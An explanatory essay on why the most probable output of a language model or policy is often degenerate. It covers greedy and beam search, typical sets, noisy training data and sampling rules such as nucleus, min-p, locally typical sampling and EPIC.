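# Why the most likely continuation of good behavior can itself be degenerate

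## Why the most likely sequence is not a typical one

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a large body of writing, then generate new text by repeatedly picking a token and appending it. Agents that play a game or drive a car can work the same way, with actions in place of tokens, and the term "sequence model" covers both. Generating a sequence also requires a rule for picking tokens. One natural rule is to look for the continuation with the highest overall probability, but for many tasks this produces text that is repetitive, bland or empty. Researchers call such output degenerate.

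Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave a well-known example in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 Large with the opening of a news story about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, then searched for a highly probable continuation. The continuation started plausibly, with a journal and a team from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, but then repeated the university's name over and over and did not mention the unicorns again.

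Newer models still get stuck in repetition loops. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that models with downloadable weights can repeat a line until they run out of token budget, sometimes in the middle of their reasoning. Loops become rarer as models grow, but *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) still reports them in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

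GPT-2's most likely continuation can be a loop even though its training text was good and the model learned a fair amount from it. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, very few of which just repeat a university's name. Holtzman and colleagues point out that language models do give high probability to well-formed text, but they give the very highest probabilities to generic and repetitive text.

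### From next tokens to whole texts

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, by the count in Aboulalaâ (2026), *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Nobody can list a probability for each. The model instead supplies one next-token distribution at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

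The bar means "given". A special end token lets the text stop, and it has a probability at each step like any other token.

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, so people use logarithms. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution, with each outcome weighted by its probability, and it measures how spread out the distribution is.

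Two more terms carry most of the argument. The mode is the single most probable sequence, which is also the one with the lowest total surprisal. The typical set is the large group of sequences whose surprisal per token is close to the average. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, write the condition for a sequence y of length T as

| −log p(y) / T − H | < ε

where H is the entropy per token and ε is a margin that one is free to choose.

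Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but the resulting sequence may not be the mode. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, that A has two equally likely successors, and that B has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.3, while the sequence that starts with B has probability 0.4. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial sequences. At each step it extends all of them by every possible token and keeps only the few most probable results. A beam of two would have found the more probable sequence here. An exact search for the mode is usually infeasible for real models, so beam search serves as an approximation.

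Plain sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the whole text is an exact draw from the model's distribution over texts. But it sometimes picks implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that these together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens will then almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. With plain sampling, the unicorn story turned into gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

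Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Sampling at temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lower values shift probability toward tokens that were already likely, and as τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had stopped using beam search by 2026 and instead cut off the least likely tokens, then sampled from the rest with a temperature setting. Some developers warn against greedy decoding. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind a family of downloadable models, says it can cause "endless repetitions" when its Qwen3-8B model reasons before answering.

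### A coin that favors heads

None of this yet explains why the mode should look strange, but a coin example does, without involving a neural network. Meister and colleagues consider 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

The most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, because heads, with probability 0.6, is the more likely result on every flip. This sequence has probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has probability 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰. That is about 11 million times lower, because replacing a head with a tail divides the probability by 1.5, and there are 40 such replacements.

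But only one sequence is all heads, while 100! / (60! × 40!), or about 1.4 × 10²⁸, sequences have exactly 60 heads. Multiplying that number by the probability of each such sequence gives about an 8% chance of getting exactly 60 heads in 100 flips of this coin. Getting 100 heads is so unlikely that in practice it never happens.

The entropy of the coin is 0.971 bits per flip, and a sequence with 60 heads has exactly that surprisal per flip. With a margin of 0.06 bits, the typical set consists of the sequences with 50 to 70 heads, which together hold about 97% of the probability. The mode, all heads, is well outside this set because its surprisal is only 0.737 bits per flip.

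The most likely sequence is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads in no particular order. The two are easy to confuse. People who ask for the most likely continuation of an article usually want something like a typical continuation, but a search for the mode finds the equivalent of all heads.

By the asymptotic equipartition property, the share of probability inside the typical set approaches 100% for any fixed margin as sequences get longer, and the number of sequences in the set grows roughly as 2 to the power T × H. At 1,000 flips, with the same margin of 0.06 bits, fewer than one run in a billion falls outside the set. All heads is still the most likely run, but its probability has dropped to about 10⁻²²².

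Unlike coin flips, the tokens in a text depend on one another, and the textbook version of the property assumes a process whose statistics do not change over time. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version without that assumption. As a text sampled from a model gets longer, its surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions the model computed while generating it. The proof requires only that non-zero token probabilities never fall below some fixed positive value. When they generated long texts with GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy in every case they plotted.

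They also found real texts that were more probable than those in the typical set. Llama had memorized an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* so well that it gave each correct next token a probability of about 99% on average, and the excerpt's surprisal fell clearly below the entropy. Even so, a sampled copy would be expected to diverge from the original after about 100 tokens. At 99% per token, the chance of reproducing 1,000 tokens without an error is about one in 23,000.

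How far the most likely sequence is from a typical one depends on the entropy of each step and the number of steps. If a coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, about 90% of 100-flip runs are all heads, so the most likely sequence is also the typical one. The same may be true of a short factual answer, but it isn't true of a story.

A typical text is also not necessarily a good one, because "typical" means typical of the model, and the model may be wrong about language. Mudireddy and colleagues note that their very long samples could be ungrammatical and repetitive and still obey the theorem. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, stress that a good fit guarantees little over long stretches. They use an earlier bound on the gap between the model's entropy and the surprisal it assigns to real text. Even if the model's error per token is only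 about one part in T for a text of length T, the bound is larger than the greatest entropy such a text could have, so it excludes nothing. This is a worst case, so it does not establish that models drift that far, only that a low training loss cannot rule it out.

### What training optimizes

Training on good text doesn't remove a bad peak. The standard method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model's parameters to make the training texts as probable as possible. In practice, the developer minimizes the average surprisal of the training tokens given the tokens before them.

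Suppose a developer has a million runs of 100 flips of the coin and fits a model with one parameter, q, for the probability of heads. If 60% of the flips are heads, the average log-probability per flip is 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.6, the coin's true probability of heads. The most likely output of this best-fitting model is 100 heads, but the chance that even one of the million training runs was all heads is less than one in 10¹⁶.

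Nothing went wrong in that training. The loss depends on the probability of each training text, not on what the peak looks like. Aboulalaâ points out that the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss, so if it has an odd peak, better training reproduces that peak more faithfully. Whether human writing has an odd peak is much less obvious than it is for the coin, and a good part of the disagreement over degenerate text is about this question.

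Maximum likelihood can also be described as minimizing a distance of sorts, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over all outcomes x. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and it changes when P and Q trade places. With the data as P and the model as Q, people call it the forward direction; swap them and it is the reverse. Maximum likelihood uses the forward one.

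Suppose 49.5% of good letters are formal, 49.5% are casual, and 1% are an awkward mixture, and that the model is too crude to have separate peaks for formal and casual letters. It can give all three kinds equal probability, or it can give formal letters 98% and each of the others 1%.

| Model | Forward KL, data to model | Reverse KL, model to data |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.51 bits | 1.31 bits |
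| Nearly all formal | 2.30 bits | 0.91 bits |

The forward direction favors the even spread, although a third of that model's letters are awkward mixtures. It averages over the data, so it heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to casual letters, which are half of all letters. The reverse direction averages over the model's output and favors the nearly all formal model. It heavily penalizes the even spread for often producing awkward letters that the data seldom contain, but it adds little penalty for leaving out casual letters.

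This conflict arises only because the model cannot match the data distribution. A sufficiently flexible model would copy the distribution exactly, reducing the divergence to zero in both directions. Real models match it only approximately, and the forward direction helps explain why they leave a little probability on many implausible tokens.

### The same question for actions

The coin argument applies to sequences of actions as well as words. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is one whole run of situations and actions, and its return is the total reward collected. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so a finished text is a trajectory.

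Suppose skilled drivers glance at the mirror in one second out of ten, at random. In any given second, "no glance" has a probability of 0.9, so the most likely 60-second sequence contains no glances, even though only about one minute in 560 passes without one. An agent that learned this policy perfectly and then always took the most likely action would never check its mirror. Real drivers consider how long ago they last looked, and a policy that did the same would do better. Still, taking the most likely action at each step can produce a sequence that hardly any good driver would.

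A base model has learned only to predict text. For chat models, developers add preference tuning, which trains the model to give higher probability to answers that people prefer, or that a reward model (a second network that predicts such preferences) scores highly. The usual objective also penalizes the tuned model for moving away from its starting point, the reference model. This penalty is a reverse KL divergence, meaning that it is averaged over the tuned model's own answers, and that choice of direction affects how varied the answers remain.

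### Three views of the problem

Some researchers, including Meister and colleagues, hold that the most likely sequence is the wrong target even for a good model, because people do not always choose the most predictable word when they write. Others blame noise in the training data. A rare kind of bad output with very few variants, such as a blank reply, can be more likely than any single good answer, even when good answers are far more common as a group. Favoring likely sequences also seems to help on some tasks, particularly those with one right answer. These positions can all be true of different cases, so the useful disputes are more specific. One is whether a better-trained model would still get stuck in loops. Another is whether a chat model keeps giving nearly the same answer because of the tuning objective, or because of the human raters and the training data. For agents, it matters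 whether imitating successful runs copies skill or just luck, and whether staying close to a trusted model is enough to prevent bad behavior.

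## The case against aiming for the most likely text

The case against aiming for the most likely text rests on two independent claims. The first is that people write less predictably than they could, so even a perfect model of good writing would give the highest probability to dull text. The second is that the most likely text usually has so little probability that nobody can judge the rest of the model by it.

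### How predictable people are

To compare human and generated text, Holtzman and colleagues used web pages from outside GPT-2's training data. They gave GPT-2 Large up to 40 tokens from the start of each page and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. They computed how probable each text was under the model and counted how many ended in a loop, meaning a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times.

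| Text | Surprisal per token | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.6 bits | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.6 bits | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial sequences | 0.6 bits | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 4.5 bits | 0.22% |

(They report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the surprisal per token in bits. The table converts it.)

The geometric average probability per token was about 68% for beam search text and about 8% for human text.

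Token probability also varies more in human text. In an example from "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration", beam search kept repeating a phrase about "the current state-of-the-art in the field of computer vision", and the probability of each token stayed close to 1. A person's review of a computer power supply repeatedly switched between almost certain tokens and very unlikely ones. The unlikely tokens tend to carry the information, such as which product the reviewer tested and what was odd about it. A search for the most probable text avoids them because each one adds several bits to the total surprisal.

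Beam search is only an approximation, but a better search seems unlikely to find text that is both good and more probable. The human text was far less probable than what beam search had already found, and widening the search made the output worse. With 64 or more partial sequences, both GPT-2 Large and the bigger GPT-2 XL ended the text immediately when given the unicorn prompt.

Holtzman and colleagues found that human writing is less predictable than the text GPT-2 rates most likely, and they suspect that this is a property of human language. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation avoid stating the obvious. If writers do the same, nobody would have a reason to write a text in which every word is the expected one, and training larger models in the same way would not fix the problem. This explanation is a conjecture, because their measurements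 don't show why people write less predictably.

### How little the mode holds

Translation ought to be an easier case for the mode, since the source sentence determines most of what a translation must contain. Eikema and Aziz (2020) tested this in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding means choosing the mode. They trained models to translate between English and German on about 5.9 million sentence pairs, and between English and Nepali or Sinhala on much less data. Then they drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence.

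On held-out sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations among those 1,000 samples together accounted for 16% to 58% of the probability on average, depending on the languages. On separate test sets, they accounted for 7% to 9% for German and English and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. For 87% of the Nepali test sentences, all 1,000 English translations were different.

The output of beam search was itself rare, appearing among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the German and English test sentences and only 5% to 8% of the Nepali and Sinhala ones.

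Blank translations were also rare in Eikema and Aziz's samples, although Stahlberg and Byrne had reported in 2019 that the most probable translation under such models is often empty. Eikema and Aziz sampled a blank at least once for between 3% and 33% of test sentences, depending on the languages. For those sentences, about 1.2 in 1,000 samples were blank. So a blank can be a model's most likely output even when the model almost always produces text.

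Beam search usually produced translations that were too short, so a researcher diagnosing the model from those alone would conclude that training had taught it the wrong lengths. The plain samples had roughly the right lengths, and their word choice was also closer to that of human translators. Eikema and Aziz conclude that much of the criticism of the models and their training should be directed at the search for the mode, because they think the mode holds so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary".

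*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that critics should look at the whole distribution, but finds this reasoning incomplete and looks for what causes bad modes. I think the gap is that a low probability does not make a text bad. If a model spread its probability over a million good translations, the one that happened to be slightly more likely than the rest would still be good, and it would look like an ordinary sample. In practice, the most likely output is often blank.

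Something must therefore favor the blank in particular. One candidate is noise in the training data. Eikema (2024) proposes another in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*. A model rarely sees the same context twice, so it has to treat different contexts as alike. If it represents "He painted the old" and "He repaired the old" in nearly the same way, it will assign probability to some words after the first phrase that people only use after the second. These small errors add up over a long sentence, until the probability is so spread out that no good sequence stands out and a minor flaw in the model can make a bad sequence the most likely. Eikema offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment.

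Eikema also doubts that human language explains why models have bad modes. Carefully chosen training data contain no blanks or loops, and models that correct grammatical errors have good modes. The result for grammar correction fits the example of the coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time, since correcting a sentence leaves few options at each step.

### Picking the candidate that agrees with the rest

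If no single sequence has much probability, a decoder can use many samples together. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a set of candidates and returns the one that is, on average, most similar to the others.

Suppose a model draws four translations of a sentence, and the most probable one is blank. A simple measure of similarity divides the number of words two translations share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "The meeting is on Monday" and "The meeting is Monday" share four of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.8.

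| Candidate | Average similarity to the other three |
|---|---|
| The meeting is on Monday | 0.46 |
| The meeting is Monday | 0.41 |
| The meeting takes place on Monday | 0.33 |
| (blank) | 0 |

A search for the mode would return the blank. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns "The meeting is on Monday" because the full translations are similar to one another, even though each is improbable. Choosing the mode is a special case of the same rule, in which similarity is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, so a text's expected similarity to a sample is its probability.

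Eikema and Aziz tried minimum Bayes risk decoding with 30 samples per sentence, measuring similarity with METEOR, a score that compares the wording of two translations. Beam search still did better on the German and English test sets, 37.1 to 34.4. Minimum Bayes risk decoding did better on the Nepali and Sinhala sets, 26.0 to 24.3, but only because of its gains when translating out of English. It was slightly behind when translating into English. They also graded the results with METEOR, which probably favored minimum Bayes risk decoding because it had used the same score to choose its translations.

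These scores count against the strongest version of the view, since beam search, which looks for high-probability text, scored best where training data were plentiful. But beam search does well partly because its search is too narrow to find the most likely text. Several earlier translation studies found that quality drops as the beam gets wider.

### How people rate likely text

For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2021), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to generate 100 continuations of equal length, ranging from very improbable to very probable. Crowdworkers rated each on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap.

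In a 2020 preprint of the study, Zhang and colleagues put the turning point at a log-probability of −58.09, or about 2.8 bits per token for continuations of 30 tokens. One of their prompts was a news story about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A continuation with a log-probability of −74 discussed the team's players, while one at −14 finished the sentence and then repeated the prompt. A much less likely continuation of a different prompt, at −229, was a string of garbled names. All the texts had the same length, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain the curve.

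For one prompt, fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples were more probable than the turning point on that curve, so nearly all fell in the range where more probable text tended to be better. For some other prompts, nearly half the samples were past the turning point. The result is evidence against aiming for extremely probable text, but it also supports moderately favoring likely text.

The ratings are noisy. Only 136 of 550 crowdworkers passed the qualifying test, and even among those, agreement on which of two texts was better was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

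Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose an explanation for the rise and fall: text seems human when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of the distribution. They suggest that much more surprisal makes text hard to follow and much less makes it boring. To test this, they fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 on short stories and BART on news summaries. They generated text with eight decoding setups, and five people rated each of 200 examples per setup and task. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 plain samples.

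For stories, the surprisal of human-written texts and the best-rated generated ones clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated ones had much lower surprisal. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range. The best texts also fell inside the range more often than plain samples did, so the result isn't just because most text falls there.

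The choice of decoders limits what we can conclude from this result. Four of the eight setups used greedy decoding or some form of beam search, so the pool contained a lot of bad text that was highly probable. If the pool had contained more incoherent samples, the worst texts might have had high surprisal instead.

Total surprisal does not fully determine a text's quality either. When Zhang and colleagues paired texts that had the same overall probability but came from different decoding methods, raters clearly preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those from plain sampling. Zhang and colleagues also built a sampler that favored probable whole texts while rejecting any past the turning point, and it did worse than every other method they tried. Two texts can have the same total surprisal even if one is moderately surprising throughout and the other is mostly predictable with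 a few absurd tokens. This is a reason to control surprisal token by token.

### Four ways to cut the distribution

Most sampling rules in common use remove some tokens at each step, rescale the other probabilities to sum to one, and draw from the remaining tokens. They differ in which tokens they remove.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p. Min-p sampling, which Minh and colleagues proposed in *Turning Up the Heat* (2025), keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's.

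Locally typical sampling, from the work by Meister and colleagues mentioned earlier, ranks tokens differently. It is based on the premise that each word in natural text has a surprisal close to the value expected in that context. The rule computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, ranks tokens by how far their surprisal is from that entropy, and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a threshold.

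Suppose a model has to continue "She opened the" and only five tokens are possible. The entropy is 2.21 bits.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Distance from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.35 | 1.51 bits | 0.69 |
| box | 0.22 | 2.18 bits | 0.02 |
| window | 0.17 | 2.56 bits | 0.35 |
| letter | 0.15 | 2.74 bits | 0.53 |
| drawer | 0.11 | 3.18 bits | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.5, locally typical sampling takes "box" first, then "window", then "letter". Their probabilities add up to 0.54, so it stops and drops "door", the most probable token. After rescaling, "box" has a probability of 0.41, "window" 0.31 and "letter" 0.28. With a threshold of 0.6, it would also have included "door".

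The other three rules always keep "door". Top-k with k = 2 keeps "door" and "box". Nucleus sampling with p = 0.7 keeps those two and "window". Min-p with a fraction of 0.4 requires a probability of at least 0.14, so it keeps everything except "drawer".

Locally typical sampling can drop the most probable token only if the combined probability of the tokens it keeps reaches the threshold. A dropped top token can therefore have a probability of at most 1 minus the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, that limit is 5%, and the top token is that improbable only when the model spreads probability over many tokens. At a threshold of 0.2, the rule could in principle drop a token with a probability of 80%.

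Now suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and four others share the rest. At the same settings, nucleus, min-p and locally typical sampling all keep only that token, while top-k still keeps two. Holtzman and colleagues' main objection to top-k is that a small k makes text bland where many words would fit, and a large k lets in bad tokens where only a few would.

In the GPT-2 experiment, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 produced text with a surprisal of 3.7 bits per token, close to the human 3.6, and 0.36% of it ended in loops. It also scored highest, at 0.97, on a test of how hard it is to tell generated text from human text using people's ratings and the model's probabilities. Top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94, and plain sampling scored 0.67. To compute the nucleus and top-k scores, however, the researchers had to mix some of the original distribution back in, because removing tokens entirely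 had pushed both scores close to zero.

### Why steer toward typical text at all

Plain sampling already draws from the model's typical set almost every time, so if people want typical text, there should be no need to steer toward it. Ahmed and Singh raised this paradox in 2026 and answered that the model's typical set differs from that of human language.

Pushing a model toward likely outcomes can make its samples more realistic, even though the most likely outcome of all is unrealistic. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a model of it has learned 55%. In 1,000 flips, the model will produce about 550 heads, while the real coin would produce so few in less than one run in a thousand. Sampling from the model at a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of heads to 59.9%, which nearly corrects the error. Lowering the temperature further overshoots, and near zero every flip is heads,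 which is the model's most likely sequence.

GPT-2 seems to have had an error of this kind. If it had matched human writing exactly, its plain samples would have had about the same average surprisal as the human text. Instead, the samples averaged 4.5 bits per token and the human text 3.6. Zhang and colleagues blame the forward KL divergence that training minimizes, because it does little to penalize a model for giving some probability to bad text.

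Ahmed and Singh's own method, EPIC, tries to correct the mismatch by looking ahead. For each candidate token, it estimates the entropy of the next few tokens that would follow, then adjusts the token's probability:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−α × lookahead entropy)

Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and their lookahead entropies are 2 and 6 in natural-log units. With α = 0.2, the probability of the token with the more predictable future rises to 69% and the other's falls to 31%. With α = −0.2, the probabilities swap. Ahmed and Singh set α so that the average lookahead entropy of the model's choices matches that of reference text, either held-out data or a larger model's output. Looking ahead from every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so the method first rules out tokens that cannot be selected in the draw. Ahmed and Singh estimate that about four lookaheads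 per step are then enough.

For any one value of α, EPIC's formula pushes every choice in the same direction, toward either more predictable futures or less predictable ones. This can correct the average predictability, but it can't steer away from both repetitive loops and gibberish, as EPIC is described as doing. A positive α that suppresses gibberish also slightly favors loops.

The tests cover stories, news summaries and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For the writing tasks, ChatGPT-5 compared each method's output with min-p's.

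| Method | Stories, wins against min-p | Summaries, wins against min-p | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 54% | 49% | 72.0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 51% | 52% | 74.4% |
| Locally typical, threshold 0.95 | 43% | 49% | 74.4% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2, temperature 1.5 | – | – | 75.6% |
| Greedy decoding | – | – | 79.3% |
| EPIC | 58% | 56% | 85.4% |

EPIC came first on all three tasks, and its stories were also more varied than those of the four truncation rules, but the margins should be treated with some caution. All the math accuracies are multiples of 1/82, which suggests the test had only 82 problems. If so, EPIC beat greedy decoding by five problems, and min-p beat nucleus sampling by one. Ahmed and Singh averaged the writing results over ten rounds of judging, but every round used the same generated texts, so the averaging does not show how much the results would change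 with new texts. They also do not name the model that generated the text.

### Which rule works best

The differences between the older rules in that table are small and may partly reflect the settings. Zhang and colleagues point out that every rule has a setting that trades variety for quality, so a comparison is fair only between settings that give equally varied text. They compared temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling on that basis, using 48 prompts, almost 10,000 texts and more than 38,000 paired ratings. The three rules were rated about equally when the text was highly varied, but when it was less varied, nucleus sampling was rated highest, followed by top-k and then temperature. Plain sampling gave the most variety and the lowest ratings.

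Locally typical sampling has a less consistent record. Meister and colleagues found its quality competitive with top-k and nucleus sampling on stories and summaries, with about as little repetition as human text. In Ahmed and Singh's test, it did worse than min-p on stories and about as well on summaries.

Min-p has drawn the most direct challenge. Minh and colleagues had presented it as better than top-k and nucleus sampling in quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reexamined that evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that Minh and colleagues had left out some of the human ratings data and misapplied their statistical tests. When they corrected the analysis, min-p did not beat the other rules in quality, variety or the balance between them. On the benchmarks, its advantage disappeared once they tuned each rule by the same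 amount.

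## The case that noisy data spoil the most likely text

For many sentences, a translation model's most likely output is a blank. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2024), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a little noise in the training data is enough to cause this, even if the model learns the data perfectly. Probability is split among a sentence's many good translations, while a blank has only one form. Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. They are rare as a group, but they have so few variants that each one is more probable than any single good output.

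The argument starts from data in which every good output is equally likely, so without the noise the most likely output would be good. The argument does not depend on whether people avoid predictable words.

### How little noise it takes

Suppose a task has N equally likely good outputs. Someone then replaces a fraction ε of the training examples with bad outputs, drawn evenly from a set of 10. A model that matches these data exactly gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one a probability of ε/10. The bad ones are more probable when

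ε/10 > (1 − ε)/N

Multiplying both sides by 10N and collecting the terms with ε gives

ε > 10 / (N + 10)

A sentence with just a subject, a verb and an object might have 20 good translations. The threshold is then 10/30, so the mode stays good until a third of the examples are bad. The abstract of a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, which lowers the threshold to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If even one training abstract in a trillion is bad, a perfect model has a bad mode, although sampling from it will produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws.

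A single bad output with probability p becomes the most likely output once the good outputs are so varied that each has a surprisal of more than log₂(1/p) bits. *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida's doctoral thesis, applies this to Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that developers often use to train translation models. In about 0.39% of its 1.9 million German–English pairs, the German text is paired with an empty English side, which corresponds to a surprisal of about 8 bits. So if translating a sentence involves more than about eight even choices between two wordings, a blank is more likely than any one good translation.

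Developers can delete the empty pairs, but Yoshida replies that other pairs are merely cut short. In one, the English for "Und der Liedtext geht weiter:" ("And the lyrics continue:") is just "And". Someone who had seen such examples would be unwise to bet $1,000 against $1 that a new batch contained no blanks. It is similarly reasonable for a model to assign blanks a small probability, which is enough to make a blank the most likely output when the text is long.

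### Copies in translation data

Another distractor is a "translation" that repeats the original sentence. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets were copies or near-copies. To measure the effect, they trained English–German models on 270,000 pairs without copies, then repeated the training after replacing some of the German sentences with the English originals.

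When 1% of the data were copies, a beam search that kept 20 partial sequences lost 3.3 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. At 10%, the score of every beam search tested fell by more than half, and only the score for greedy decoding fell less.

Greedy decoding is safer here because a copy begins with an improbable word. The model gives the first word of the source sentence a probability about equal to the share of copies in the training data, which is low, so greedy decoding passes over it, while a wide beam keeps it as a candidate. After about three copied tokens, the model assigns almost all the probability to further copying, so the copy's total probability barely drops. If that total starts at 1% and stays there, a normal translation whose words each have a probability of 60% becomes less likely than the copy at the tenth word.

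Ott and colleagues had already pointed out that even a perfect model might return a copy of the source sentence if no good translation were as probable. But their models were not perfect. Two people's French translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU score of 44.5 against each other, while two samples from the model scored only 28.6. The model spread its probability more widely than people do, which left less for each good translation and made it easier for a copy to be the most likely output. Noise in the data and learning errors probably both contributed.

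Wider beams did much less damage when Ott and colleagues removed suspicious training pairs and also rejected outputs that shared at least half their words with the source sentence. Changing how the decoder chooses an output also helps. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) trained models on data with around 10% copies. Beam search produced copies about 50% of the time, while minimum Bayes risk decoding produced them less than 10% of the time. A copy has little in common with the other candidates, so minimum Bayes risk decoding seldom picks it.

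### When sampling is the one that fails

Other noise has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories, all equally good, in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of this collection produces about 10 misspellings per story. The chance that a sample has none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. (Yoshida and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that all 100 words are misspelled.)

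Yet the most likely story has no misspellings, just as the most likely run of the biased coin is all heads. With the story, though, people want the atypical result.

Yoshida's thesis combines the two kinds of noise in the example of a television with a damaged cable. Static covers every frame, and one frame in 1,000 drops out, leaving a black screen. Predicting the next frame by sampling reproduces the static. Choosing the most likely frame removes it, but if more than 1,000 real frames are about equally plausible, the prediction is always a black screen.

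Top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and low temperatures all suppress random noise. They usually prevent empty outputs too, because ending a text at the first step is improbable. Yoshida and colleagues argue that searches for the most likely text have no comparable protection.

### When the rare output is correct

A distractor can also be a valid output. Suppose a chat model correctly gives a 1% probability to refusing a request, and always refuses in the same words. If more than 99 helpful answers share the other 99% equally, each has a probability below 1%, and the refusal is the single most likely output. Seven independent choices between two wordings are enough to produce 128 answers. A system that always returned the most likely output would then refuse every time, even though the model gives a 99% probability to helping.

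*Making the Most of your Model* raises this possibility for the stock refusals of chat models. Varying the wording of the refusal would help only a little. If ten equally likely refusals have a total probability of 1%, each has a probability of 0.1%. Each helpful answer would still be less likely than any one refusal if the other 99% were spread evenly over 991 helpful answers, instead of the 100 needed when there is only one refusal.

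The thesis also uses the example of a request for a sonnet. At a conservative one bit per word, there are 2¹⁰⁰ good sonnets of 100 words. Suppose a model reproduces the whole range of answers that human raters would give top marks. That range could include the reply "I can't." if the original model sometimes wrote it and a rater sometimes gave it top marks by accident. For the reply to be less probable than each sonnet, the product of those two chances would have to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At least one of them would then have to be below about one in a quadrillion, and human raters make mistakes more often than that.

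Real chat models are much less varied than this ideal one. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the replies began with "Upon". Yoshida concedes that searching for the mode might work well on such a model, since each of its usual answers has a fairly high probability. The problem would return if the model's answers were made more varied.

### How to find the exact mode

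The argument so far is arithmetic on imagined data. Testing it on a real model requires finding the exact mode, which beam search only approximates.

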